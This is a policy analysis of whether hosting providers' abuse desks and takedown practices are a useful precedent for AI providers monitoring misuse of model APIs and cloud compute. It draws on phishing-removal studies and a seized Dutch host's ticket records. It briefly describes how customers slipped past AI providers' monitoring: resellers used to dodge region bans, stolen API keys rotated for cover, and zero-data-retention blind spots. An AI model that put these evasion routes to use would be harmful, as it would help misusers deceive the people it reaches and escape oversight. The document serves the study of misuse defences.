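# Abuse desks and takedowns at hosting providers as a precedent for monitoring misuse of AI APIs and cloud compute

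## Hosting providers, AI providers and the argument from precedent

Hosting providers rent out servers or web space on which customers put their own content and programs. Some customers use what they rent to imitate a bank's login page, spread malware or send spam. For decades providers have kept abuse desks, the staff and systems that receive reports of abuse and decide what to do about them. The usual remedy is a takedown, which means removing the material or suspending the server or account behind it.

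Companies that sell access to AI models now also monitor what customers do, investigate suspected misuse and ban accounts. Hosting providers have done this for longer, and researchers have measured much of their record from the outside, so it may help show what AI providers can expect to achieve. Whether the evidence applies to AI providers depends on how the two kinds of service work, and one example of each shows most of the differences.

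### A phishing page and a network of dating apps

A phishing page copies a real login page to collect the passwords of people who mistake it for the original. A criminal who wants to put one up can order a cheap virtual server through an automated form and pay with a stolen credit card. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists (lists of addresses from which other networks refuse mail or traffic), wrote in *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012) that such customers expect the host to close the account quickly. A stolen card hides their identity and saves them money.

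The criminal copies a bank's login page onto the server and emails the link to as many people as possible. The bank then learns of the page from its customers, its spam filters or its own logs. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017) describes these routes. The bank, or a company it pays to do this, looks up who runs the server and sends that provider an abuse report, a message saying that one of its customers is causing harm. Someone at the abuse desk opens the link, sees a bank's login page on a server that no bank rents, and suspends the server, which removes the page for everyone. The criminal can still sign up again under another stolen identity, and Spamhaus describes customers who do this.

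Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real case of AI misuse. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells access to them through a model API, which lets customers' software send prompts to a model on the provider's computers and receive its output. An app studio in China wanted to use Claude to run a network of more than 20 dating apps. It got access through resellers, businesses that buy access from a provider and sell it to customers the provider does not know. This let the studio switch between accounts and get around Anthropic's ban on customers in certain regions.

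The apps promised human company. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three personas, to take the video calls that Claude could not. Its standing instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and nobody reading a single conversation could have seen the deception or the money behind it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with other AI companies whose models the studio was also using. The ban cut off the supply of text, but Anthropic had no control over the apps.

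Anyone with a browser could have confirmed the phishing page. In the dating-app case, the evidence was a pattern across many conversations, and the people receiving the messages did not know they were talking to a model, let alone which company's model it was.

### Kinds of hosting, and how a report finds the provider

How much an abuse desk can do depends on what the customer rents. The table simplifies the distinctions in M3AAWG's *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015), guidance from an industry working group on spam, malware and other network abuse.

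| Kind of hosting | What the customer rents | Who runs the software | Who deals with abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Space on a server that other customers also use | Provider | Provider and customer |
| Virtual private server | A separate part of a server, usually with administrator rights | Customer, on the provider's operating system | Customer |
| Dedicated server | A whole machine | Customer, including the operating system | Customer |
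| Resold | Space that the customer sells on as a hosting company in its own right | Reseller or its clients | Reseller or its clients |

The last column concerns who has to fix the problem, though a provider can still cut off service. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 people who work at hosting companies and web agencies. Almost all said they would remove phishing, malware or illegal content once they had evidence of it, whatever kind of hosting the customer had. They were much less willing to fix the outdated software that lets attackers in, which they saw as the customer's responsibility.

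Most of these companies do not look for abuse either. Those that own their hardware monitor network traffic, memory and processor load, but mainly to keep the service running, so they often miss a hacked site that puts no strain on the machine. Abuse desks therefore rely heavily on outsiders to report abuse on their servers.

Outsiders reporting abuse usually start from the IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Public WHOIS registers list the organisation that holds each block of addresses. M3AAWG asks providers to list an abuse contact there and to keep a mailbox at the standard address, "abuse@" followed by the company's domain. Someone who receives a phishing link can then find the right inbox in a few minutes.

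The lookup does not always identify the right company. One common reason, explained in Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse*, is that millions of websites route their traffic through Cloudflare for speed and protection, so the public records show Cloudflare's address instead of the host's. Cloudflare cannot delete a page it does not store, but it forwards the report to the site's operator and the actual host. Reports also take an indirect route when hosting is resold. One provider told Stivala and colleagues that it owned no addresses and received abuse reports only through the company it rented from. Resellers can also sell to other resellers, and M3AAWG notes that each extra layer can slow the handling of a complaint.

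The same problem affects anyone who counts abuse per provider. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (2017) points out that the company that routes traffic to an address does not always host anything there. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) warns that when a small company leases part of a larger company's network, counts based on routing data can attribute abuse at the small company to the larger one. The 2017 study used WHOIS records instead and identified 45,358 hosting providers.

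An IP address may also serve one customer or hundreds. *Uncovering IP Address Hosting Types Behind Malicious Websites* (2021) treats an address as dedicated if it serves a single domain, or if all its domains have the same registered owner. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017) counts a company as a shared hosting provider if at least one of its addresses serves more than ten domains, and finds 1,350 such companies worldwide. A network that blocks a shared address also blocks the innocent sites hosted there.

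A provider needs grounds to act on an abuse report. The law sometimes provides them, but providers usually rely on their acceptable use policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do. Spamhaus warns that a provider without one invites legal threats when it cuts off an abusive customer, and that spammers seek out hosts with weak policies. AI providers also rely on such policies. Anthropic has a usage policy and a separate policy on the regions it serves, and the dating-app studio had set out to evade both.

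### What an AI provider can see

*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens when a customer uses a model over an API. The customer's software sends a request. The provider checks that the sender has an account and permission to use the service, runs the model on the input, and returns the result. The check usually uses an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer.

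The provider can record data at every step, including the request's time and size, the sender's IP address and account, the input, and the model's response. It can use these records to build a profile of each customer's normal use. Providers already collect some of this data because they charge by use and have to count requests.

In principle, an AI provider sees far more than a host that monitors processor load, because every prompt passes through the provider's computers and software can score each one for signs of misuse. There are two large exceptions. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. And when customers go through a reseller, the account belongs to the reseller, so the provider may be looking at the mixed traffic of many users it doesn't know.

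AI providers have fewer outsiders to help them find misuse than hosting providers do. Banks, security companies and volunteers can all find a phishing page, because it must be accessible to victims to work, but only the customer and the AI provider see a prompt. AI providers do get some outside help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools, and one investigation of a Russian influence operation began with a tip from a research group. But such tips generally concern what the customer later did with the output elsewhere. However, Anthropic may see a propaganda campaign while the customer is still planning and writing it, whereas a social media company usually finds it once the posts are already circulating.

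Rented cloud compute is much more like a dedicated server than an AI API is. The customer rents processors and runs its own programs on them, which may include an AI model that it has trained or downloaded. Prompts go to the customer's software, and the cloud provider routinely has only a record of how much computing the customer used and when. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of monitoring, depending on who runs the model. If the cloud company serves the model itself, an automated system could inspect content and keep logs only when a precise filter flags something like pathogen development. Otherwise, the company could look for unusual patterns of computing, such as the heavy use that a search for software vulnerabilities might require. According to the paper, however, inspecting content on the necessary scale may be neither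 lawful nor commercially viable, and harmful workloads may not look unusual enough to stand out. Some proposals would therefore have cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

### Malicious customers and hijacked ones

The criminal with the stolen credit card was a malicious customer, someone who signed up to do harm. But a great deal of abuse comes from honest customers whose site or password an attacker has taken over. M3AAWG puts most phishing in this second group and blames outdated software on customers' websites. But some providers told Spamhaus that half of their new subscriptions were fraudulent. These claims are compatible, since one is about phishing and the other about sign-ups, though both are practitioners' impressions and more than a decade old. Stivala and colleagues heard more recently that attackers both break into badly configured virtual servers and buy servers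 themselves.

The sensible response depends on whether the account is fraudulent or belongs to an ordinary customer. For an ordinary customer, M3AAWG's procedure is to confirm the complaint, tell the customer what is wrong and which terms it breaches, and allow time to fix it. The provider suspends the account if the customer does nothing and terminates it if the abuse continues. For a fraudulent account, M3AAWG advises giving no warning and not letting the account holder retrieve any data. An abuse desk that confuses the two will either tip off a criminal or shut down a small business whose owner forgot to update a plug-in.

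Model APIs have the same two populations, and what thieves steal is the API key. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group, which the company calls Storm-2139, that resold illicit access to AI services along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. The keys belonged to paying customers who had left them exposed on a public platform. Microsoft noticed one stolen key in July 2024 and revoked it, but more soon appeared on an anonymous message board. The company sued in December, seized a website, and helped the affected customers improve their security. Thieves may also get in without a key. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) relays a warning that malware on users' computers had copied their logged-in sessions, which the thieves then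 used at the owners' expense.

Stolen access also attracts thieves because it offers what Anthropic calls cover, meaning that whatever the thief does appears under the owner's name. One French-speaking hacktivist, who attacked European political parties and media in the spring of 2026, collected exposed keys and rotated between them so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Anyone who visits a hacked website can see its phishing page, but an AI provider has to tell the thief's requests from the owner's under the same key, and banning the account would punish the victim.

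### The argument from precedent

Proposals to monitor the users of AI services predate the current chatbots. Javadi and colleagues made one in 2020, when the services on sale included face recognition, translation and speech. They suggested warning signs for providers to look for, such as a very high rate of face-detection requests, which might point to mass surveillance, or repeated attempts to find the same person in many images. They stressed that such signs would often show only that a case deserved a closer look. Their discussion came closest to hosting on the question of legal liability. European law shielded hosts from liability for customers' material so long as they stored it passively and did not know that it was illegal. It was unclear whether a company that runs a model for its customers counts as passive, and monitoring them might give it the knowledge that ends the protection,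 so providers might prefer not to monitor.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued more broadly for keeping models on the developer's computers and letting customers use them remotely. A developer that offers a model through an API can monitor use, block customers who break the rules, and change the rules as new dangers appear, whereas it cannot take back a model published as a file or see what people do with it. Shevlane compared this approach to that of laboratories that make DNA to order and screen the orders first. Neither proposal relies on the record of abuse desks, although both describe much of the work that abuse desks do.

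The argument from precedent is that hosting companies have reduced abuse of their services by acting on evidence about their own customers, and that AI providers, being in a similar position, can expect a similar result. The argument depends on seven premises. The first four are claims about hosting, and the other three must hold for the hosting experience to carry over to AI.

1. Providers act on evidence of abuse. A credible report leads to a takedown often enough to matter.
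2. Faster action reduces harm. A phishing page that disappears within an hour should catch fewer people than one that stays up for a week.
3. A provider's practices affect how much abuse it carries. If size, price and type of hosting explained everything, a better abuse desk would change nothing.
4. Removed abusers do not simply continue elsewhere at the same level. The term for such continuation, whether at another provider or under a new account, is displacement. If it were complete, every abuse desk could do its job well and the total amount of harm would stay the same.
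5. AI providers can detect misuse in time to prevent harm, even though the evidence lies in prompts and usage that no outsider can inspect.
6. AI providers can keep banned customers out, including those who come back with a new identity, a stolen key or a reseller's account.
7. The cost in errors and lost privacy is acceptable. To find misuse, an AI provider has to examine the private work of a great many customers who have done nothing wrong, and it will sometimes ban one of them.

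## How an abuse desk decides which reports to act on

The argument from precedent assumes that hosting providers act when they receive evidence of abuse, but outsiders can't see most of their decisions about abuse reports. Industry guidance describes how an abuse desk should work, staff have told interviewers how they think theirs works, and seized records show what one company actually did.

### From the inbox to the closed account

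An average-sized hosting or internet service provider can easily receive thousands of abuse reports a day, according to Jhaveri and colleagues. The inbox also gets a lot of junk, but Spamhaus warns that an ordinary spam filter may hide reports the desk needs, because complaints about spam tend to look like spam.

M3AAWG recommends a ticketing system that dates each report, sends the reporter a ticket number to acknowledge it, and lets staff find all reports about the same problem. One compromised server can prompt hundreds of complaints, and without a search function staff can spend the day reading duplicates.

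The abuse desk then has to decide whether the report is true. Hosting staff interviewed by Stivala and colleagues said they cared more about evidence, such as server logs, than about who had sent it, and they usually looked at the reported site themselves. Some were still wary of reports from strangers, because a self-described security researcher may exaggerate a trivial flaw in the hope of payment.

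The desk also has to work out which customer is responsible. A report usually gives an IP address, but providers reassign addresses, so staff need to know who was using it when the abuse happened. If that customer is a reseller, the desk can't trace the abuse any further, and the reseller has to search among its own customers.

An ordinary customer then gets a notice and time to fix the problem, followed by suspension and termination if needed. The suspension can be partial. For instance, a repeat spammer might temporarily lose only the ability to send email. Before terminating an account, M3AAWG advises, providers should consider the number of violations and how quickly the customer dealt with them, but also the size and age of the account. A big, long-standing customer can therefore expect more patience than a new one for the same abuse.

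Few of the companies interviewed had a written procedure for deciding which reports to act on. Larger companies tended to have a separate abuse department, while at small ones a single employee might do everything. Either way, whoever handled the ticket usually made the decision.

### Which reports should come first

M3AAWG's guidance sorts complaints into five levels of priority:

- **Critical:** child exploitation, other harmful content, and theft of the provider's own data.
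- **High:** servers that control botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline.
- **Medium:** phishing, malware and automated password guessing.
- **Low:** spam, and websites that spam advertises.
- **Very low:** defaced web pages, port scanning (probing other people's machines for ways in) and spam in website comments.

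In 2015, M3AAWG rated copyright complaints as high or medium priority in North America, where the law gives providers a strong reason to respond, and as lower priority in Europe.

Staff can depart from the order case by case, since a massive spam campaign may matter more than a server that controls a dormant botnet. M3AAWG also tells providers to consider who sent the report and how badly the problem could damage the provider's reputation, so even the recommended order mixes harm to victims with harm to the provider. It suggests a faster process for trusted reporters. A well-known blocklist operator might qualify, although staff would still handle an ongoing denial-of-service attack before its spam complaint.

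### What a Dutch host did with 1.3 million reports

Researchers can rarely check whether an abuse desk follows any such order, but Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg were able to because Dutch financial investigators had raided a hosting company in 2020 and copied its records. Their paper, *Tickets to Hide*, was presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The company, which the paper does not name, has its own data centre in the Netherlands and a handful of staff. It had appeared on lists of the worst hosts since the early 2010s, and the police and the press called it bulletproof, meaning it deliberately ignored abuse reports. It changed its name several times, moved its registration to the Seychelles, and was still in business in 2025.

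The records run from August 2011 to September 2020 and contain 1,309,540 abuse reports and 9,227 notifications to customers. The researchers sorted the reports by keyword and found that 95 of a sample of 100 were sorted correctly. Matching reports to notifications was harder because the company often opened a new ticket to write to a customer. In those cases, the researchers looked for reports about the same IP address from the preceding two weeks. One notification could cover many reports, and one covered 1,575 spam complaints that arrived on the same day.

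By this count, the company notified a customer after 2.6% of reports. The rate rises to 9.7% without copyright complaints, which made up about three quarters of the total and almost never led to a notification. The table compares the findings of Bijmans and colleagues with M3AAWG's priorities.

| Kind of abuse | M3AAWG priority | Reports | Followed by a notification | Median time to notification |
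|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and other harmful material | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
| Botnet controllers and denial-of-service attacks | High | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 hours |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34.0 hours |
| Port scanning and comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 hours |
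| Copyright and trademarks | Varies | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 hours |

The company's record roughly matches M3AAWG's order, except that the company gave spam more attention than phishing, malware or botnets, all of which M3AAWG ranks above it. This is largely because of who was sending the reports.

The company often acted on Spamhaus's reports, whatever kind of abuse they described. The reports led to a notification 60% of the time for spam, 83% for port scanning and comment spam, and 84% for botnet controllers. In a 2011 ticket, the company explained to a customer why it had begun to take Spamhaus seriously: "Spamhaus listed your IPs, and we didn't care." Spamhaus had then listed larger blocks of addresses and finally the company's whole network, and thousands of people could no longer send email.

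Netcraft, a company that gets phishing pages taken down, cannot do that to a network, yet 72% of its phishing reports led to a notification. For PhishLabs, a similar service, the figure was 54%. Both check their reports carefully and supply detailed evidence, which makes the reports easy to act on. Netcraft also keeps checking whether the page is gone, so its reports are harder to ignore.

Most automated complaints led to no action. One system sent the same complaint about a denial-of-service attack every 15 seconds. Another, Fail2Ban, protects servers against password guessing and can send a complaint automatically after several failed logins. It produced at least 57,562 reports, or 39% of the category that also includes phishing and malware, and they rarely led to a notification. The category's low notification rate is therefore weak evidence of how the company treated a well-documented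 phishing page.

The company rarely acted on copyright holders' complaints unless it feared the complainant. One takedown service sent 126,085 reports, which led to four notifications. But when BREIN, the Dutch anti-piracy organisation, complained, the company gave customers 12 to 24 hours to fix the problem, explaining that "we cannot afford problems with these people". Its response to complaints that came through Cloudflare depended on who had originally written them.

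Reports of child sexual abuse material show how much the reporting channel can matter. Only 16% of reports from the main British hotline and 24% of those from the Dutch one led to a notification, and reports from individuals got almost no response. Late in the period, probably under government pressure, the company opened a web portal for takedown requests, and 94% of the reports filed there led to a swift notification. The notification rate for reports of this material rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020.

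However, those rates probably make the company look better than it was. CyberTip, a Canadian hotline, kept sending its reports by email, and the company sent back more than 38,000 automatic replies telling it to use the portal. That is about four times the number of reports about such material in the whole dataset, so most of the emails that triggered those replies seem to be missing from the count. The researchers suspect that the company deleted reports from its mailboxes in those years.

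Of the 3,114 customers linked to abuse reports, the company terminated only four, all for denial-of-service attacks. These attacks clog the company's own network and slow down its other customers, and they were the only kind of abuse the company looked for itself. It never terminated a customer over child sexual abuse material. One customer's image-hosting sites drew 585 reports of such material in four years before the police forced the company to shut a site down. In 2014 the company cut off every server of a reseller it accused of selling bulletproof hosting, but the two soon reached an agreement and resumed business as before.

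### Why a notification is not a removal

A notification is only a message to the customer, who may delete the material, ignore the message or, if they are a criminal, treat it as a warning. According to Spamhaus, some providers pass spam complaints to the spammer without checking that the problem is fixed, and the spammer takes the complainers off the mailing list and keeps emailing everyone else.

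The tickets show that some customers of the Dutch host deleted files, and that the company sometimes threatened to suspend those who did not. But Bijmans and colleagues did not measure how much of the reported material disappeared. The company also wrote to some customers to help them stay online. After repeated complaints on behalf of the English Premier League, for example, it asked a customer for permission to move a server to a "more offshore" address.

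The rates also count reports rather than incidents, so they can be too low or too high. A single customer drew 29,623 complaints in two years, mostly about port scanning, and by ignoring that customer the company left a great many reports unanswered. The researchers matched notifications only to earlier reports, so a complaint that arrived the day after a notification counted as unanswered unless the company sent another notification. On the other hand, a third of the notifications matched no surviving report, and the researchers generously counted each of them as the answer to one. The number of reports is also a poor guide to the amount of abuse. From 2015 the company made streaming customers put a takedown form on their own sites. Copyright holders then complained to those customers directly, so the company's count fell whether or not piracy did.

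The company is also unlikely to be typical, because researchers get records like these only when the police have seized them. Bijmans and colleagues do not claim that their percentages apply to the industry. The hosting staff in Stivala and colleagues' interviews gave a much better picture of how they treat phishing and malware, but they were volunteers, one per company, and nobody checked their accounts against records.

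The Dutch company is more useful as a hard case. Bijmans and colleagues conclude that it did as little as it could and acted mainly to protect its business. Pressure that worked on this company would probably work on a more cooperative one, but a report it ignored might well have succeeded elsewhere. On this evidence, premise 1 should be qualified to say that a reluctant provider acts on some credible reports, mainly when the reporter can harm it or has made acting easy.

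### What makes a provider act

Without outside pressure, a hosting provider has little reason to spend money on abuse, because someone else usually suffers the harm. One owner told Stivala and colleagues, "Our infrastructure does not care about phishing," but also felt a duty to stop the company's machines from attacking others. Staff are also expensive, and at one large company about 50 people looked after hundreds of thousands of customers. Jhaveri and colleagues cite 2008 interviews in which internet service providers put the cost of a single support call at 8 to 16 euros, which is high compared with the price of a basic hosting plan. Hosts also say that customers are often unwilling to pay for a clean-up.

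A blocklist makes inaction harmful to the provider and its other customers, whose email may go undelivered. When Spamhaus lists an address, it emails the company responsible for it, and only that company can get the listing removed, after dealing with the problem. For a spammer with a dedicated server, that usually means disconnecting the machine. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, the same list covers phishing pages, malware and botnet controllers, so the threat of undelivered email also gives providers a reason to act on abuse that doesn't involve email.

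Listing a wider range of addresses, as Spamhaus did to the Dutch host, is meant to put more pressure on the provider. In *Policy in Action*, a talk on behalf of Spamhaus, Stith (2024) described this as a rare last resort for networks that fail to fix a problem, lie about having fixed it, refuse to act or do not answer. It works because innocent customers have their email blocked and complain to the provider.

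Losing its internet connection is worse for a host than losing email. Spamhaus also publishes a much shorter list of networks from which it advises others to drop all traffic. The carriers that link hosts to other networks have sometimes disconnected the most notorious hosts. The Dutch company sent 93 notifications after complaints through one such carrier, Level 3, possibly because it feared being cut off. This pressure is not always reliable. Spamhaus complains that some intermediaries knowingly keep rogue hosts as customers and, when challenged, say they simply had one bad customer.

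Pressure from police and government also led the Dutch host to act, though the company resented it. When it passed on reports of child sexual abuse material, it told customers, "We only sent you this because authorities demand us." In 2020, while the Dutch justice ministry was publicly pressing hosts about such material, the company suggested parting ways with a customer that had drawn 382 reports.

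The law mostly works by making it risky to ignore a report. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives providers a safe harbour from liability for their customers' copyright infringement if they act when a copyright holder notifies them. This is why M3AAWG ranks such complaints so much higher in North America. The protection means less to a company outside the country. The Dutch host replied "DMCA is USA law. We are not in the USA" when a customer asked whether streaming live sport was allowed.

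The European Union's Digital Services Act, in force since February 2024, requires hosts to have a notice-and-action procedure. They must accept and assess reports, but may still decide not to act. Under the Act, national authorities also appoint trusted flaggers, expert organisations whose reports must get priority. M3AAWG had recommended similar priority handling as a voluntary practice. Bijmans and colleagues see a case for national flaggers for copyright, since copyright law differs between countries, but think international ones would be better for spam and malware. Their records end more than three years before the law took effect, so they cannot show whether the law would have changed the company's behaviour.

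Legal risk can also discourage action. Stivala and colleagues heard another reason why hosts leave outdated software for customers to fix, which is that a host might be liable for the damage if it broke a website while trying to repair it.

### Which of these pressures reach an AI provider

Blocklisting was among the strongest pressures on the Dutch host, and it has no close counterpart for a model API. Spam arrives from an IP address, so the recipient's mail server can refuse mail from that network. Text from a model reaches its victim through the customer's app or email account, usually with nothing to identify the company that runs the model. Even a victim who identified the company could not disrupt service to its other customers, as a blocklist can, to press it to deal with the offender.

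If a customer's programs attack other networks from a rented cloud server, the victims can complain to the cloud company, and Spamhaus can list the server's IP address. But a customer who uses rented processors to generate fake identity documents sends no hostile traffic, so there is nothing for a blocklist to record.

Some AI providers depend on other companies as a host depends on its carriers. A provider that rents computing power, or sells its models through another company's platform, could in principle lose access to either. But the supplier would need a reason to threaten this. Level 3 had one because outsiders could trace an attack to a network and complain. The people deceived by the dating-app network could hardly have complained to the model's provider, let alone to the provider's suppliers.

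The four terminations suggest that an AI provider will act fastest against misuse that hurts the provider itself. Customers who do not pay, or whose traffic slows the service for others, are a problem whatever they use the model for. A fraudster who pays the bill and sends a modest number of requests does no direct harm to the provider, just as a phishing page does not harm the server that hosts it.

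Governments can pressure an AI provider much as they can a host, by questioning it, searching its offices or taking it to court. Legal duties to handle reports would work less well for AI providers, because they rely on somebody outside the company finding the abuse and saying where it is. A hotline can send a host the address of an illegal image. If the hotline suspected that an AI model had produced the image, it could send the provider a copy, but the provider would then have to search its own records for the account responsible, and there might be none if that account had zero data retention.

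Staff cost is also a problem for AI providers. Software can score prompts far more cheaply than people can read them, but someone still has to judge the doubtful cases. A host can leave much of the searching and checking to Netcraft, whose clients pay for it. An AI provider has to do most of that work itself, so it pays for finding misuse as well as acting on it.

Publicity may make up for some of the missing pressure, since a well-known AI company has a reputation to lose. The evidence from hosting is mixed. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an experiment in which publishing how much spam came from each network reduced spam overall but did not affect the worst offenders. Publicity also requires someone to discover the misuse, and for a model API that is often the provider, which can then choose whether to publish its findings.

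## Whether reports get abuse removed, and how much speed matters

The Dutch host's records show when it wrote to customers, but not how long the reported material stayed online. Premise 2 is that faster action reduces harm. A page that is taken down can come back, because the attacker can often get in again through the same vulnerability. Even a page that never returns may have caught most of its victims before it was removed. Most research measures only whether pages disappear, because anyone can check whether a page still loads, while victims are much harder to count.

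### Removal time and why its average misleads

Removal time is the time from the first sighting or report of abusive material to its disappearance. Researchers measure it by collecting reports and repeatedly loading the reported pages. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) took reports from PhishTank, where volunteers submit and check suspected phishing links, and tested each page twice an hour. They discarded duplicates and the many pages that were already gone when they first checked. That left 1,695 ordinary phishing pages from eight weeks in early 2007.

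These pages lasted 62 hours on average, but the median was 20 hours. More than half (57%) disappeared within a day of the report, while one lasted over seventeen weeks. A few such long-lived pages raise the mean well above the median.

The removal times closely fit a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For any lognormal distribution,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2),

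where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and measures how unequal the removal times are. Suppose the median is 20 hours and σ is 1.5, which is close to what Moore and Clayton found. Then σ²/2 is 1.125, exp(1.125) is about 3.08, and the mean is about 62 hours. If σ were 1, the same median would go with a mean of only 33 hours.

In this example, the half of the pages removed first account for 7% of the total hours that phishing pages spend online. The slowest tenth, which last more than about 137 hours (nearly six days), account for 59%. Halving the removal time of every page in the faster half would therefore cut the total by about 3%, while removing each of the slowest pages at 137 hours would cut it by 36%. An abuse desk that wants to reduce the total should look for forgotten reports before it tries to speed up the easy ones.

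Moore and Clayton suggest that the distribution has this shape because a removal requires several independent things to go right. For instance, someone has to find the page, and the host has to know what to do about it. Most pages come down quickly, but if one of these things goes wrong, a page can stay up for weeks.

The median also depends on which pages researchers count. Leaving out pages that were already gone makes removal look slower than it was. A later study by the same researchers included these pages with a removal time of zero, and the median for ordinary phishing fell by 20 hours to zero. Because the counting method changed, this drop doesn't mean that hosts had become 20 hours faster.

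### How many victims a faster takedown saves

The time a phishing page spends online matters only if people keep visiting it. Moore and Clayton estimated how many did from traffic statistics that some hacked websites published, which also covered the phishing pages attackers had added. Across the 20 sites with usable daily figures, an average of 21 people per site submitted details on the day of the report and 15 the next day. The daily average then ranged from 5 to 25, and at many sites responses stayed fairly high until the page disappeared.

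Some of these people were only insulting the phisher. The researchers found 414 responses that phishers had stored where others could read them, and 214 were obvious fakes, with names like "Die Spammer". They therefore halved their estimates, to about 18 victims for a page that disappears within a day of the report and 8 more for each further day it stays up.

At the average removal time, this comes to about 30 victims per page. If every page had been removed within a day, the number would have been 18, or 40% lower. Premise 2 therefore holds for phishing, but with a limit, because most of an average page's victims had already given up their details by the end of the first day. Moore and Clayton concluded that takedown reduces the damage even when slow, but was not fast enough to be the only defence.

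The estimate is rough because it rests on twenty sites. The researchers left out another that drew more than 500 responses in a single day because other data for it were missing. It is also unclear how much harm the oldest pages do. If each page gained 8 victims a day for as long as it lasted, the slowest tenth in the example above would account for about 39% of all victims. The true share is probably lower, because phishing pages depend on spam to bring in visitors, and Moore and Clayton later argued that a page months old does little harm once the spam has stopped. But one fake PayPal page, on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority, kept receiving responses for a month and a half.

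Removing a server also achieves less when the attacker has planned for it. About half of the reports to PhishTank in those weeks concerned one group, the rock-phish gang. The gang registered meaningless domain names and pointed them at hacked machines, which relayed visitors to a hidden server holding up to 20 fake bank sites. When a host disconnected one of these machines, the domain name switched to another. The gang then began using fast-flux, in which a domain name points to five machines for a short time and then to another five.

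| Kind of phishing | Number | Mean removal time | Median removal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 1,695 | 61.7 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Rock-phish domain names | 421 | 94.7 hours | 55.1 hours |
| Fast-flux domain names | 57 | 196.2 hours | 111.0 hours |

The fast-flux names used 4,287 addresses in eight weeks. Half of those addresses stopped working within 18 hours, but the median domain name lasted 111 hours, so judging the defenders by how quickly machines went offline would have overstated their success. The practical remedy was for the registrar, the company that sells domain names, to suspend the name. But neither the registrar nor the company hosting a machine could easily recognise the fraud, because the registrar saw only a meaningless name and the host saw only relayed traffic.

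Providers also tended to be slow at first and to improve with experience. Phishing pages began to appear on the Italian free host alice.it in April 2007. The host removed none until early May, but acted much faster after that. Registrars in Hong Kong and China were likewise slow in the first month that the gang used their domain names. A gang that keeps moving to inexperienced providers can therefore benefit from slow removal for a long time, even if every provider eventually improves.

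### Who wants the page gone

Some material disappears much faster than the rest. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, compared several kinds of illegal or fraudulent site. For ordinary phishing, they followed attacks on two brands owned by one large e-commerce company and checked whether each page appeared in the company's own list of known attacks.

| Material | Who pursued it | Sites | Mean (hours) | Median (hours) |
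|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web space, known to the company | The company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on hacked machines, known to the company | The company | 105 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Phishing on free web space, missed by the company | Not the company | 155 | 114.7 | 29 |
| Phishing on hacked machines, missed by the company | Not the company | 88 | 103.8 | 10 |
| Phishing on fast-flux networks | Mainly banks | 314 | 96.1 | 25.5 |
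| Fake escrow services | Volunteers | 696 | 222.2 | 24.5 |
| Recruitment of money mules | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308.2 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Pharmacies on fast-flux networks | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,370.7 | 1,404.5 |

Fake escrow services promise to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive, then keep it. They usually don't imitate an existing company, so no company has a brand to defend. Money mules pass on stolen funds for a share, often believing that they have a real job. Recruiting them hurts banks as a group, but no single bank could be sure that removing a recruitment site would help it rather than a competitor.

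Moore and Clayton concluded that the incentives of whoever asks for removal matter more than the law, the kind of material or the attacker's technology. The pharmacies are good evidence that technology matters less. They used the same kind of network as the fast-flux phishing sites but lasted 14 times as long, because nobody seemed to be trying to remove them. The law also seems to have mattered less. No legislation set out how to report a phishing page or penalised hosts that ignored reports, and courts almost never got involved, but most system administrators recognised a crime and removed the page.

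Websites with images of child sexual abuse stayed up longer than anything else that people were actively trying to remove, even though the images were illegal almost everywhere. Britain's hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation, expected removal within about two days when the host was in Britain. When the host was abroad, it passed its report to the police there, and sometimes to a local hotline, and took no further action. It told the researchers that contacting foreign hosts directly would be "treading on other people's toes". Banks and the companies they hire, by contrast, write to the host wherever it is. The police also have reasons to wait, such as collecting evidence and looking for the people responsible.

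These comparisons are observational. The data for different kinds of site come from different months and lists, and the researchers did not know what kind of hosting the child abuse sites used. The pages that the company missed may also have been harder for anyone to find. Even so, the gap between about 4 hours and more than 100 is hard to dismiss, and it appears on both free web space and hacked machines. It suggests that the main delay for ordinary phishing was in finding and reporting the page, since hosts acted quickly once the company complained.

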